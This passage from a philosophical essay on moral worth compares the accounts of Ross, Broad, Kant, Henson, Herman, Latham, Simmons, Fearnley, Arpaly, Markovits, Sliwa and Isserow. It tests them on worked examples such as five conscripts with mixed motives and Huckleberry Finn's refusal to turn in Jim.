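Broad thought that some types of act are better done from affection and others from duty. Visiting a friend in hospital seems to be of the first type, and marking an examination of the second. Ross can agree that the best visitor has both motives. But if a visitor has only one, Ross must prefer duty, while Broad can prefer affection. The examiner is a problem for Ross too. If she passes a deserving student from a sufficient sense of duty and also from fondness, Ross's rule for composite motives seems to make her act better than it would be without the fondness. Broad could say that fondness has no place in marking.

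Ross and Broad also disagreed about whether rightness contributes to the value of an act. Orsi's *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* quotes Ross's claim that a man who rightly pays a debt does not thereby add to the sum of values in the universe. For Ross, any intrinsic value the action has comes from its motive. Broad held that the value of an act depends on its rightness and its motive together, so an ideal action would have to be right and come from the motive that suits acts of its type.

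Suppose two people send medicine to a sick stranger out of the same concern, but one has been given a mislabelled bottle and sends the wrong drug. Ross would call their acts equally good morally, because he judged agents by the effects they foresaw. Broad could say that the right act is more valuable as a whole, even if both people deserve the same credit. Ross and Broad differ more clearly over Carla's return of the wallet. Because her motive was neutral, Ross would say that returning it was good only for its effects, such as the owner's relief. On Broad's view, it can also matter that what she did was right.

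## Whether a dutiful act with a second motive has moral worth

Ross held that a second motive does not reduce the moral worth of an act done from a sufficient sense of duty, unless the second motive is bad. Kant seems to have been stricter, since he found moral worth in the philanthropist's help only after grief had removed every inclination to give it. In *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979), Richard Henson considered what Kant could have held about people who have both kinds of motive. His critics have since proposed several rival rules.

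The five conscripts from the discussion of Broad are useful for comparing these rules. Duty was George's only motive for enlisting, while the other four also disliked seeming cowardly. Harold's duty motive was both sufficient and necessary, Ivor's was sufficient but not necessary, Jack's was necessary but not sufficient, and Kenneth's was neither.

### Henson's two models

Henson asked what people mean when they say that an act has moral worth. According to Banham (2011), in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*, he thought they could mean that the agent was in a fit moral condition at the time, or that the agent won a significant battle against evil. Each meaning gives a rule:

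- **Fitness report:** a dutiful act has moral worth if the duty motive was present and would have been sufficient alone, whatever other motives the agent had.
- **Battle citation:** a dutiful act has moral worth only if duty was the agent's sole motive for it.

George, Harold and Ivor all get good fitness reports. Only George earns a citation, because the other two had help.

Henson found the battle-citation model of moral worth in the *Groundwork* and the fitness-report model in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*. He used the difference to answer Schiller's joke about a man who worries because he enjoys serving his friends. The man has reason to worry only if two claims are both true. The first is that enjoyment removes the moral worth of his help, and the second is that doing one's duty without earning moral worth is a moral defect. Henson thought Kant accepted only the first claim in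 the *Groundwork*. Nobody has a duty to get into situations that call for a moral battle, just as nobody should start a war to win medals. In the later book, Kant accepted only the second claim, so a man who enjoys helping his friends can still get a good fitness report.

This defence makes Kant inconsistent. Henson accepted that, and explained it by saying that Kant had not paid enough attention to overdetermined actions.

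### Herman on the motive the agent acts on

In *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), Barbara Herman objected that the fitness report leaves "would have been sufficient" unclear. The phrase could mean either that duty would have been enough without the other motive or that it would have been enough even if the other motive had opposed it.

An example in Fearnley (2022), *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, illustrates Herman's objection to the first reading. A politician volunteers at a food bank because she wants to relieve suffering and because it will help her career. Either motive alone would be enough. Then she learns that the newspapers plan to call her a hypocrite, because her own welfare reforms have made people depend on food banks. If her career now gives her a reason to stay away, her concern for the poor may be too weak to outweigh it. Herman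 concluded that someone like this does the right thing only because her motives happen to agree.

On the second reading, duty has to be strong enough to outweigh any other motives the agent might have. *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), also by Banham, explains that this reading turns the fitness report into a kind of battle citation. The reading also makes moral worth much the same as virtue, so ordinary people can hardly ever earn it.

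Harold passes the test on the first reading but fails it on the second, even though Broad called his action fully conscientious. If his friends did not care whether he enlisted, his duty motive of strength 8 would still overcome his fear and love of comfort, which total 6. But if his friends were pacifists who thought that only a coward would obey the call-up, his dislike of seeming cowardly, of strength 3, would count against enlisting. The opposition would rise to 9, and he would stay at home. A dutiful act passes on the second reading only if the duty motive is stronger than the resistance and the other motive combined.

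Fearnley defends the second test by arguing that the politician treats her career as a reason, and that a reason can count against an act as well as for it. But acting dutifully is harder when the second motive is reversed than when it is absent. Harold would have enlisted without his friends' encouragement, so it seems wrong to call his enlistment lucky just because he could not also have withstood their contempt.

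Herman's own rule was that a dutiful act has moral worth if duty was its primary motive, meaning the motive on which the agent acted. She relied on Kant's distinction between incentives and motives. An incentive is anything that attracts a person to an act. It becomes a motive only when he adopts it as a reason for acting and so includes it in his maxim. Ivor can therefore like the thought of his friends' respect and still enlist solely because he ought to.

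Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, points out that Herman's account solves only the easier half of the problem. Herman allows Ivor several incentives, but if he enlists both from duty and *in order to* win his friends' respect, his act has no moral worth. Even a kind second motive has this effect. Charging fair prices has moral worth when a greedy shopkeeper does it from duty, against her wish for profit, but not when a shopkeeper does it both from duty and because she cares about her customers. Many people would find that as hard to accept as the view Herman set out to correct.

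Herman's rule also leaves something to luck, because whether a person acts from duty may depend on how weak the temptation happens to be. Simmons reports Herman's reply that luck affects who is able to act in a morally worthy way but does not make the act less worthy. This is reasonable, but Henson could give the same reply. Harold is lucky that his friends are not pacifists, and this luck may only have put him in a position to do something worthy.

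Herman held that people who act from duty do right non-accidentally, which seems to require that the duty motive never leads anyone to do wrong. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* argues that the motive can lead people to do wrong, and that Kant thought so too. Broad's conscientious Thug would be an example.

### Whether a motive can be present without moving anyone

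In 1994 Noa Latham argued that nobody can have several motives for an act and be moved by only one of them. Lewis White Beck had made a similar complaint about Kant's defenders in 1955. If each of two motives would lead me to do something, Beck asked, how can only one of them be effective when I do it? Latham concluded that we should take Kant at his word that an act has moral worth only if duty is the agent's sole motive.

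Only George's act has moral worth on this rule, as on the battle citation, but for a different reason. Henson's citation is an honour for winning without help from another motive, whereas Latham holds that Harold's second motive, being present, must have helped bring about his act.

The objection is convincing if motives are forces. When two people push a car in the same direction, we can't say that only the first is pushing it. The objection is less convincing if, as Vogelmann holds, people choose which of their reasons to act on.

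Ferguson (2012), in *Kant on duty in the groundwork*, argues that the dispute depends on Kant's theory of freedom. If motives always work as causes, Herman's position fails, and so does her criticism of Henson. But Ferguson denies that Latham's conclusion follows, because there can still be a criterion for saying that duty determined an act to which other motives contributed. Broad's tests suggest one. If two people pushed the car but only one could have moved it alone, it is natural to credit that person with moving it. Harold's act could have moral worth for the same reason.

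Herman's rule may not satisfy people who want to give credit for kindness, even if she is right about motives. Isserow (2022) points out in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive* that, on Herman's view, an agent can feel sympathy but cannot act on it if his act is to have moral worth.

### Simmons on acts and persons

Simmons thinks that Henson and Herman both mistakenly treat duty as a pull that can be stronger or weaker than other pulls. On his reading of Kant, everyone feels the attraction of both duty and self-love, and what matters is which one a person makes a condition of the other. A good person pursues her own interests only when duty permits. A bad person does her duty only when it doesn't conflict with her interests, but she may still behave as impeccably as a good person for years.

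An act can lack moral worth even if the motive of duty was enough to produce it. Suppose a shopkeeper would be honest if profit were not at stake, but her principle is to be honest unless dishonesty pays. In a competitive market, her wish to do right may be enough to keep her honest without any thought of profit. Her act would have moral worth on Henson's fitness-report account, but Simmons denies that she or her act has any.

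Simmons gives separate rules for acts and persons. An act has moral worth if the agent does it from duty, while a person has moral worth on an occasion if she has adopted the moral maxim, whatever motive she acts on. For example, a mother who is committed to helping others may feed her child out of love. Her act has no moral worth, but she does, because she would have fed the child on principle if her love had failed. Someone committed to duty but too weak to do it on a particular day can also have moral worth as a person, and Simmons thinks that person's self-reproach expresses the commitment.

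Given this distinction, if Ivor had resolved to do his duty whatever his friends thought, he had moral worth as a person even if he enlisted that day to impress them. Jack may also have had moral worth as a person if he had made the same resolution but lacked the strength to carry it out alone.

It is less clear what counts as adopting a maxim. Simmons grants that people in ordinary life can commit half-heartedly to a strict principle, such as never eating chocolate again. He thinks Kant would have treated the half-heartedness as an exception in the maxim itself. But then Harold's maxim must contain an exception for pacifist friends, although he has never thought about such friends. Such a maxim looks like a summary of what Harold would do in various circumstances. Simmons would then need to say which circumstances count, just as Henson does.

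### Duty as a limiting condition

Herman also described duty as a limiting condition on choices it does not settle, such as where to have lunch. The agent does what she wants, but only if it is not wrong. Pomona College's notes on her paper compare this to a wish to save money, which stops someone from buying an extravagant car but gives her no reason to buy a car at all. Unlike thrift, duty can also move a person to act by itself.

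Some philosophers think that duty can also be a "secondary" motive for acts that duty requires, meaning that it only limits what a person does from other motives. Isserow's example is Beth, who helps her friend John move house because he needs her and she promised. She would not have helped him if victims of a disaster had needed her medical skills more urgently. On the simplest version of this view, a right act has moral worth if the agent would not have done it had she judged it wrong.

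The proposal is partly a response to an example by Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. If he saves his wife only after reflecting that this is permissible, he seems to have had one thought too many. If duty is his secondary motive, he can act directly from love.

However, the simplest version credits the conscripts too readily. Suppose that each man's duty motive would have opposed enlisting just as strongly if he had judged enlisting wrong. Kenneth's duty motive, at 3, would then have raised the opposition to 9. His dislike of seeming cowardly was only 7, so he would have stayed at home, as would the other four. All five therefore pass, although Kenneth enlisted mainly to avoid being called a coward. Philip Stratton-Lake avoids this result by also requiring the agent to act on the facts that make the act right. Kenneth's wish not to seem cowardly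 is not a response to such facts, and neither would be a wish by Beth to impress John.

Isserow objects that moral worth does not require a limiting condition. She thinks that devoted parents' great and permissible sacrifice for their child deserves moral credit even if they would have done the same had it meant breaking a more important promise to someone else. She also doubts that a motive that stays in the background can explain why an act deserves credit. Suppose Beth does all the work on a joint university project, and her partner Don tells her he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. Don deserves no credit for her success, and Isserow thinks that a sense of duty that would have moved the agent in other circumstances, but did not in fact do so, likewise adds nothing to an act's worth.

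Some defenders of the view, such as Paul Benson, require the background commitment to be strong and lasting. This requirement is too strict. In another of Isserow's examples, Don is a thoroughly selfish man who is overcome with concern for a child in a collapsing building and risks his life to save her. His act surely has moral worth, even if he goes back to being selfish the next day.

The best reply is to require less. Isserow mentions a version, suggested to her by Edward Elliott, that requires only that the agent would not have done *this* act if it had been wrong. Don can meet that condition during the rescue without being committed to morality in general. Isserow rejects this version too, because people's willingness to do right has odd limits. A woman who holds a stranger's baby while he boards a train might have refused if she had been wearing an expensive blouse. But this example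 doesn't seem to count against Elliott's version. That the woman might have refused to do something right because of her blouse doesn't show that she would have held the baby if holding it had been wrong.

The reply does not resolve the objection about the devoted parents, who would have made the sacrifice even if it had been wrong. A defender of the view has to either deny them credit or accept that some acts have moral worth even though the agent would have done them had they been wrong.

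Marcia Baron has a better answer to the objection that a background motive does nothing. She argues that a commitment to duty also leads people to reflect on how they should live and to revise their plans, so it may have shaped Beth's friendship long before the move. But Baron values duty mainly as a feature of a person's conduct over time. Her view therefore provides no way to judge a single act, such as a conscript's decision to enlist, or to distinguish Don's rescue from the good deeds he does to get ahead.

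### Fearnley on what the agent would have done

Fearnley holds that a right act has moral worth if the agent did it for the reasons that make it right and would also have done it for those reasons in a range of other normal circumstances. Once this threshold is met, each further circumstance in which the agent would have done it adds to the act's worth.

Fearnley wants to avoid two extreme views of overdetermined acts. The first is that all of them have moral worth whenever one of the motives is good, which gives the politician credit even if she would have abandoned the food bank at the first bad headline. The second is that none of them do, which denies credit to a person who helps a friend move house because she promised and also because she enjoys helping. On Fearnley's rule, moral worth depends on how robust the good motive is. The politician gets no credit if her concern for the poor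 is so weak that she would often stay away when volunteering did not suit her.

A motive's robustness is different from the strength of the desire an act displays. In Fearnley's example, Kirke and Lola each give a £500 bonus to charity. Kirke's concern for the cause has a strength of 50, but his wish to keep the money has a strength of 49, and he agonises for hours. Lola's concern has a strength of 40, and she feels no temptation. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder measure credit by the strength of the good desire displayed in the act, so Kirke would get more. Fearnley thinks this penalises Lola for having no selfish desire to overcome. On these numbers, Lola's motive also looks more robust, since a slightly stronger temptation would have stopped Kirke.

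Fearnley's account has difficulty explaining why hardship matters, though. She starts from the thought that Jane, who has just been bereaved, deserves more praise for baking a friend a birthday cake than John does for baking one in ordinary circumstances. But if John would also have baked his cake while grieving, their motives may be equally robust. Jane's grief then gives us better evidence of her motive without adding to the worth of her act. Someone attracted to Henson's battle-citation view will think Jane also deserves credit for what she actually overcame.

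#### How different the circumstances may be

Fearnley argues against considering only circumstances very similar to the actual ones, because a small change can make an act much harder. For example, Aisha runs a marathon for charity, but would have dropped out if she had tripped at the start and broken her ankle. The two cases might differ only in the position of a shoelace, yet nobody would think less of her because she would have dropped out with a broken ankle.

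Fearnley therefore considers normal circumstances rather than similar ones. Circumstances are normal if they are statistically common and fit people's actual rules and expectations. Runners do not normally break an ankle at the start, so Aisha's accident is irrelevant. Hostile press coverage of politicians is normal, so it is relevant. Fearnley also considers only circumstances in which the act is right, so she can credit the devoted parents regardless of what they would have done if their sacrifice had been wrong.

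She does not say in how many circumstances an agent must pass, and doubts that anyone could say exactly. A more serious problem is that what is normal depends on other people. If Harold's friends were indifferent to his enlisting, he and Ivor would both still enlist. If they disapproved mildly, so that each man's dislike of seeming cowardly counted against enlisting at half strength, Harold would face an opposition of 7.5 and still enlist, but Ivor, whose dislike has a strength of 7, would face 9.5 and not enlist. So George's motive is the most robust, then Harold's, then Ivor's. Jack would enlist only if his friends approved.

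But suppose Jack lives in a town where everyone admires soldiers and always has. His friends would then approve of his enlisting in nearly all normal circumstances, and he would enlist, partly from duty, in almost all of them. If he moved to a town with many pacifists, he would often not enlist. Fearnley's rule could therefore give his act more worth in the first town, although his motives are the same in both. She argues that luck could not persist across so many different circumstances, but Jack would be lucky in his neighbours in nearly all of them.

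Isserow would object to any test of this kind. An inexperienced painter may produce a beautiful self-portrait on a sunny day, even if the colours would have come out too warm on a cloudy one. The portrait is still an achievement, and Isserow thinks a right act can be a moral achievement in the same way if the agent's motive was suitably related to what made the act right. Some robustness may be good evidence of such a motive without being the reason the agent deserves credit.

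### The verdicts on the five conscripts

The table shows what each rule implies. The results for Fearnley's rule depend on the assumptions that the duty motive is a response to the reasons for enlisting and that some indifferent and disapproving friends are normal. For Simmons, the table gives only the verdict on the act.

| Rule | George | Harold | Ivor | Jack | Kenneth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
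| **Henson: fitness report** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Henson: battle citation** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Herman: primary motive** | Yes | If duty was his only reason | If duty was his only reason | No | No |
| **Latham: sole motive** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Simmons: act from duty** | Yes | If he acted on the moral maxim | If he acted on the moral maxim | No | No |
| **Limiting condition alone** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
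| **Fearnley: robust motive** | Yes, most | Yes, less | Perhaps | Probably not | No |

The rules differ most over Harold and Ivor. Henson's fitness report depends only on how strong each man's motives are, but Herman's and Simmons's rules also depend on what he took as his reason or maxim. Only Fearnley ranks Harold above Ivor, because Ivor cares more about his friends' opinion and so would give in to their disapproval sooner.

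Denying moral worth to Harold's act seems too strict, for the same reason that Broad counted such acts as fully conscientious. Ivor's case is harder, as Broad also found.

Jack may deserve more credit than he gets under most of these rules. Under the fitness report rule, Ivor gets credit even though he would have acted without his duty motive. Jack gets none, although he would not have acted without his, because Henson asked only whether duty was sufficient. Jack could get some credit under a rule that allowed degrees of worth, since his duty motive was necessary but not sufficient on its own.

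## Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Under most of the rules applied to the conscripts, an agent gets credit only if his wish to do his duty played some part. Fearnley's rule instead requires him to have acted on the facts that make the act right, which a person can do without thinking that the act is right, or even while thinking that it is wrong. Philosophers who discuss this possibility usually use Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn as their example.

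### Huckleberry Finn

In chapter 16 of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck and his friend Jim are travelling down the Mississippi on a raft. Huck is running away from an abusive home, and Jim from his owner, Miss Watson. They are close to the place where Jim will be legally free, and Jim is feverish with excitement. Huck feels feverish too, because he has just realised that he is to blame for Jim's escape. People in rural Missouri, where he grew up, treat slaves as property like any other, and he has never questioned this. As he sees it, he is helping to rob Miss Watson, an old woman who never harmed him.

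Jim then talks of saving money to buy his wife and children out of slavery, and of stealing the children if he cannot buy them. Huck is horrified. He decides to go ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". He sets off in the canoe, pretending he is only going to look around. As he paddles away, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but tells himself he has to go through with it.

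Huck soon meets two slave-hunters, who ask the colour of the man he left on the raft. He tries to tell the truth, cannot get the words out, and says the man is white. He then stops them from checking by making them believe the man is his father and has smallpox.

Back on the raft, Huck is miserable and sure he did wrong out of weakness. But he thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Since doing right is troublesome and brings no greater reward than doing wrong, he decides to do "whichever come handiest at the time".

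Huck acted akratically, and Broad would have called his action contra-conscientious. Kant would have had to deny it moral worth, since Huck cannot have acted from duty if he believed his duty was to turn Jim in. Arpaly uses the term "inverse akrasia" for doing the right thing against one's best judgment, as Elif did when she returned the wallet.

### Why Huck could not turn Jim in

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring someone misfortune. He insists that such feelings are not judgments about what one ought to do. He points out that all the reasons in the passage are on the side of conscience. Huck thinks about Miss Watson, what he knew and could have done, and the stranger who owns Jim's children. When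 Jim calls him a friend, Huck paddles more slowly without considering what friends owe each other.

Arpaly thinks that if Huck is merely soft-hearted in this way, he is a racist boy who did something good by accident. One of Bennett's own examples supports calling it an accident. A sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave way to sympathy, she would keep him in her arms, which might well be wrong. If Huck had the same kind of feeling, he was lucky that it favoured the right act. Kant makes the same argument from luck about the philanthropist.

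Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck deserves praise, and calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". While he and Jim travel together, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks as he does, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He comes to perceive Jim as a person like himself, although he never draws that conclusion. At one point he finds himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable for someone who really saw black men as subhuman. Arpaly treats him as the opposite of people who profess liberal opinions but cross the road when a person of another race appears. On this reading, Huck cannot turn Jim in, largely because Jim is a person, and that is also a reason why helping Jim is right. Huck does not know that it is a moral reason, or even that he is acting on it.

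Bennett's evidence does not count much against this reading, because Huck tells the story himself and would not mention a reason he had failed to notice. A detail in the passage Bennett quotes even supports Arpaly. When Jim talks of stealing his children, Huck is sorry to hear it because it is "such a lowering of him". Huck seems to have expected better of Jim, as one would of a person but not of property.

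Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts both readings. In notes for a reading tour in 1895, Twain introduced this episode by claiming that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Holton concludes that Twain's Huck is torn between his conscience and a feeling that he already recognises as moral. He also quotes Twain's memory of seeing, at age ten, a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. Twain believed that the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed to him "somehow wrong", though he could not have explained why. If Huck is like the young Twain, he has two conflicting moral judgments and can put only one of them into words.

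Holton also criticizes the sharp distinction Bennett draws between sympathy and morality. Bennett offered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as someone who felt sympathy for his victims, overrode it on principle, and suffered stomach pains as a result. But in the speech Bennett quotes, Himmler said that decency was owed only to "those of our own blood". He had also complained of the pains by 1928, long before the murders. So Himmler is not an example of a man whose sympathies opposed his morality.

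Arpaly and Markovits have both replied that it does not matter what Twain meant, as long as someone could be the way they describe Huck. Holton objects that readers admire Huck after many pages about him and Jim, so we cannot change his psychology and assume that they would admire him just as much. This is a fair warning, but Arpaly's case does not rest on Huck alone. She also describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates. Holton complains that she only sketches this example. Still, most people have met someone like the student, and few would say that his help deserves no credit because it is wrong by his own theory.

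### Arpaly's account of moral worth

According to Arpaly, a person deserves moral praise for a right act if she did it for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly begins with Kant's shopkeeper, whose honesty seems accidental even though he intends it. She then imagines a world in which some invisible hand ensures that the profit motive reliably produces right acts. The shopkeeper's honesty still seems accidental there, so the explanation does not seem to be that the wish for profit often leads people to cheat. His honesty is like the good fortune of someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read an excellent novel, since what attracts that reader to the book has nothing to do with what makes it good.

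Arpaly then argues that someone who acts from a wish to do right can also fail to act for the reasons that make the act right. In her example, Ron is an extremist who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He very much wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He is correct that he ought not to kill her, but her being Jewish has nothing to do with why killing her is wrong, so Arpaly gives him no credit for refraining.

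Ron's case is meant to show that acting from the wish to do right is not sufficient for moral worth, and Huck's that it is not necessary. One could reply that Ron lacks moral knowledge, and that a wish to do right deserves credit when the agent knows what is right. Arpaly allows that the wish and the knowledge together may be sufficient, but she denies that they are necessary, because Huck has neither when he lies to the men.

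She also thinks praise comes in degrees. Someone who keeps responding to moral reasons in hard times deserves more praise than someone who would soon stop.

### Markovits's thesis

Markovits (2010) argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that an act has moral worth if and only if the considerations on which the agent acted (the motivating reasons) coincide with those that make the act right (the justifying reasons).

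An agent gets credit for a right act if, and only if, he acts for the reasons that make it right and cares about those reasons for their own sake. He doesn't have to believe that the act is right or overcome a temptation. A man who helps someone in need so that people will call him a hero gets no credit, even though he would not have helped if there had been no need.

On this thesis, Ben deserves credit for returning the wallet, because the owner's distress moved him and helps make returning it right. Elif deserves credit for the same reason, although she thought she was doing wrong. Carla deserves none. Farid's case depends on whether he responded to the fact that somebody had lost the wallet and would want it back, or acted out of habit. Ada is harder to place, because the rightness of an act is not one of the facts that make it right.

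In one of Markovits's own examples, a dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers, but would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger. The strangers' danger justified the rescue and was the dog-lover's reason for it, so on Markovits's thesis the rescue has moral worth, even though she would have chosen the dog. That seems correct, since few people would think less of the rescue on hearing about the dog.

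Rozeboom argues that a person can be moved by moral reasons and still fall short because she has no regard for the people involved. Suppose Sonia takes soup to a sick neighbour because he is hungry and cannot cook. She has no further aim, but his hunger bothers her only as a crooked picture would, and she doesn't care about him. Her reason seems to be the fact that makes her visit right, yet most people would give her less credit than they would give a visitor who cared about him.

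A defender of the thesis can reply that the man's hunger is only part of what justifies the visit. It also matters that he is a person whose suffering counts, and Sonia is not moved by that. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, describes the justifying reasons in this fuller way, using the example of someone who saves a child from a burning house because the child needs help and because the child's life has value.

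Few rescuers think about the value of life when they act, which is a problem for this reply. As the list of justifying reasons gets fuller, fewer people act on all of them. Arpaly's reading of Huck suggests a solution, because on that reading Huck responds to Jim's being a person without ever thinking about it in those terms. A rescuer might respond to the child's value in the same way. But then we cannot infer a person's motivating reasons from what she was thinking at the time, which makes it harder to tell whether they match the justifying ones.

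Markovits also counts the thesis against utilitarianism, because she finds that the two together have implausible implications. One such implication could be that almost no one who is kind deserves credit for it. If an act is right because it produces the most happiness overall, someone who nurses a friend simply because he is ill does not seem to act for the reason that justifies the act. A utilitarian could answer that the friend's relief is part of the overall happiness, and so part of the justification. Someone more confident of utilitarianism than of Markovits's thesis could instead reject the thesis.

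### The objection from accident

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whose argument Isserow discusses, objects that a person can act for the right reason and still do right by accident. In one example, Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to save the friend great embarrassment. That is what makes giving the lift right, so on Markovits's thesis the act has moral worth. But Sliwa imagines a case in which Jean could prevent the embarrassment only by killing the friend's ex-boyfriend. The desire to spare a friend embarrassment does not itself rule out killing him. Sliwa concludes that Jean did right by accident and that her act has no moral worth.

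Isserow finds this slightly unfair, because few people have such indiscriminate helpful desires. She would gladly help a friend set up a computer, but it does not follow that she would help the friend set off a nuclear bomb. She thinks the real worry is that a helpful desire does not guarantee that someone would refuse to help with such things. Even without imagining what Jean might do in other situations, one can worry that she has hit on a reason that matters without understanding why it matters. Someone who understood that embarrassment matters because it hurts a person would see that being killed matters far more.

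Sliwa holds that an act has moral worth only if the agent is moved both by a concern to do what is right and by knowledge that the act is right. The concern alone is not enough because, as Thomas Hurka pointed out, a person with that concern might help Herman's art thief out of a false belief that helping people takes priority over respecting property. Requiring knowledge excludes this case, since if a person knows that an act is right, then it is right, and she could not easily have been mistaken about it.

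This requirement also seems to explain why Ron's restraint lacks moral worth. He correctly believes that he ought not to kill Tamara, but he bases the belief on a racist error, so he does not know it. Sliwa can therefore agree with Arpaly about Ron and still think that moral worth requires a concern for rightness. She cannot agree with Arpaly about Huck, because he does not even believe that helping Jim is right.

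#### Isserow's reply

Isserow thinks that the appeal to accident gives Sliwa's side no advantage. Sliwa rejects the idea that Jean's credit depends on how she is disposed to act in other circumstances, since we want to know why Jean gave this lift. But a person knows that an act is right only if she could not easily have been wrong, and this also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Sliwa could reply that the agent still actually has the knowledge. Isserow accepts that this reply fits the wording of the principle that only actual motives count, but she thinks it defeats the purpose. The principle is meant to keep moral worth within reach of people who are not especially virtuous or wise, including children and wrongdoers who are trying to reform.

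In her main example, John sees a child drowning in the sea. He wonders whether saving the child would violate duties to himself, but he is slightly more confident, with good reason, that he is required to save her. Because he wants to do right, he jumps in and rescues her. He is not sure enough to know that he is doing the right thing, so Sliwa has to deny that the rescue has moral worth.

Sliwa tries to soften such verdicts by dividing an action into parts. Her example is Peter, who gives to a charity that, unknown to him, makes a famine worse. She gives him no credit for supporting that charity, but he can deserve credit for giving away part of his income and for following expert advice. This does not help with John, because it would be odd to praise him for scanning the water and swimming towards the child but not for saving her.

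Isserow therefore proposes that what a person would have done in other circumstances is only evidence of why she acted. Suppose someone dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It does not matter that she would have stayed on the bank if her dog had been a Great Dane. If she would have stayed there with nobody watching, that does seem to matter, but only because it suggests that she wanted applause.

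Isserow thinks good motives are still not enough. Cara wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief, so she tosses a coin and gives because it lands tails. If giving was right, she did right by accident, because she had no insight into whether it was right. Isserow requires the agent to care, for its own sake, about either the rightness of the act or the facts that make it right, and to bring the act about competently. Competence requires justified beliefs but not knowledge. John meets this condition, as does Jean if she is justified in believing that she ought to help, but Cara does not.

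That proviso appears to exclude Huck, whom Isserow also wants to credit, because he did not believe, justifiably or not, that he ought to help Jim. She could weaken the condition so that the agent needs justified beliefs only about the facts that make the act right. Huck had good grounds for believing that Jim longed to be free and that telling the two men about him would end his chances. With this change, Huck would get credit and Cara still would not, as long as she acted only on the coin.

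#### Different kinds of accident

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "accident". Rozeboom lists five plausible conditions on which a person does right non-accidentally. Arpaly's version of Huck and her extremist get almost opposite results:

| It is no accident that someone does right if... | Huck | Ron |
|---|---|---|
| with the same motives, he would do right in similar circumstances | Probably | No, if the victim might not have been Jewish |
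| he intends to do what is right | No | Yes |
| he does what is right intentionally | No | Yes |
| the rightness of the act is one of his reasons | No | Yes |
| his reasons are relevant to its rightness | Yes | No |

Someone who already thinks credit requires a concern for rightness will choose one of the middle three conditions, and someone who agrees with Arpaly will choose the last. Rozeboom concludes that requiring right acts to be non-accidental adds no further test for theories of moral worth, because the best theory will determine which kind of accident matters. *One Desire Too Many* similarly concludes that an argument from accident gives no reason to think virtue includes a desire to do right as such.

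Even on Isserow's view, if Jean would kill to spare a friend embarrassment, that is evidence about what moved her when she offered the lift. But it is hard to believe that an ordinary kindness earns credit only if its motive is guaranteed never to lead to murder.

### Recording judgment and motive separately

If Arpaly or Markovits is right, a classification of voluntary actions has to record what the agent judged separately from what moved him. Suppose four boys each tell the slave-hunters that the man on the raft is white:

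| | Judges the lie | Moved by | Broad's class in 1940 | Moral worth for Markovits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Huck, as Arpaly reads him** | Wrong | Jim's being a person | Contra-conscientious | Yes |
| **Tom** | Wrong | Fear of the men's guns | Contra-conscientious | No |
| **Umar** | Right | Jim's being a person | None | Yes |
| **Victor** | Right | Hope of a share in Jim's savings | None | No |

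Broad classified Huck and Tom together because both acted against their consciences, whereas Markovits judges each boy by his motive. Broad had no class for Umar or Victor, who did what they thought right, but not because they thought it right. Kant's division separates Umar, who acted from an immediate inclination, from Victor, who acted from self-interest, but Kant denied moral worth to actions of both kinds.

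Huck's judgment may still affect how much credit he deserves. Ross thought that a man acts worse if he gives to charity when he believes he ought to pay his creditor, and Huck likewise arguably showed some disregard for what he thought was his duty. Arpaly can answer that this supposed duty was to treat a man as property, so Huck ignored no genuine moral reason in neglecting it. That answer fits Elif less easily, because her children's need was a real reason to keep the money, even if it was not a good enough one.

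## Acting from the wish to do what is right

Ada returned the wallet because she wanted to do what is right. Kant holds that only this motive gives an act moral worth, but Markovits's thesis leaves it unclear whether Ada deserves any credit. Some philosophers think something is wrong with her motive.

Philosophers usually call Ada's motive a concern for what is right *de dicto*, Latin for "about what is said". She wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Ben's concern is *de re*, "about the thing". He wants to spare the owner distress, which is part of what makes returning the wallet right.

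In *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly offers a test for telling the two concerns apart. Suppose a clever lecturer convinces both Ada and Ben that finders have a duty to keep what they find. Ada will keep the next wallet she finds, while Ben will return the next one he finds anyway and say that if this is wrong, he would rather be wrong. Most people have both concerns, so the test works only for simplified characters. It also doesn't measure how strongly a person feels either concern, which Arpaly points out can be vivid or, when the person is tired or depressed, hardly felt at all.

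### The hospital visitor and the rescuer

In an example of Michael Stocker's, retold by Crisp (1998) in *Virtue ethics*, a hospital patient thanks a friend for visiting, and the friend replies that it was nothing, since morality obviously required her to come. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that people should value what motivates them and seek what they value. He thought modern ethical theories make this impossible, because nobody can achieve what is valuable, such as a friendship, by acting only for the reasons these theories give. On his view, people must therefore either go without such goods or live with a split between their values and their motives.

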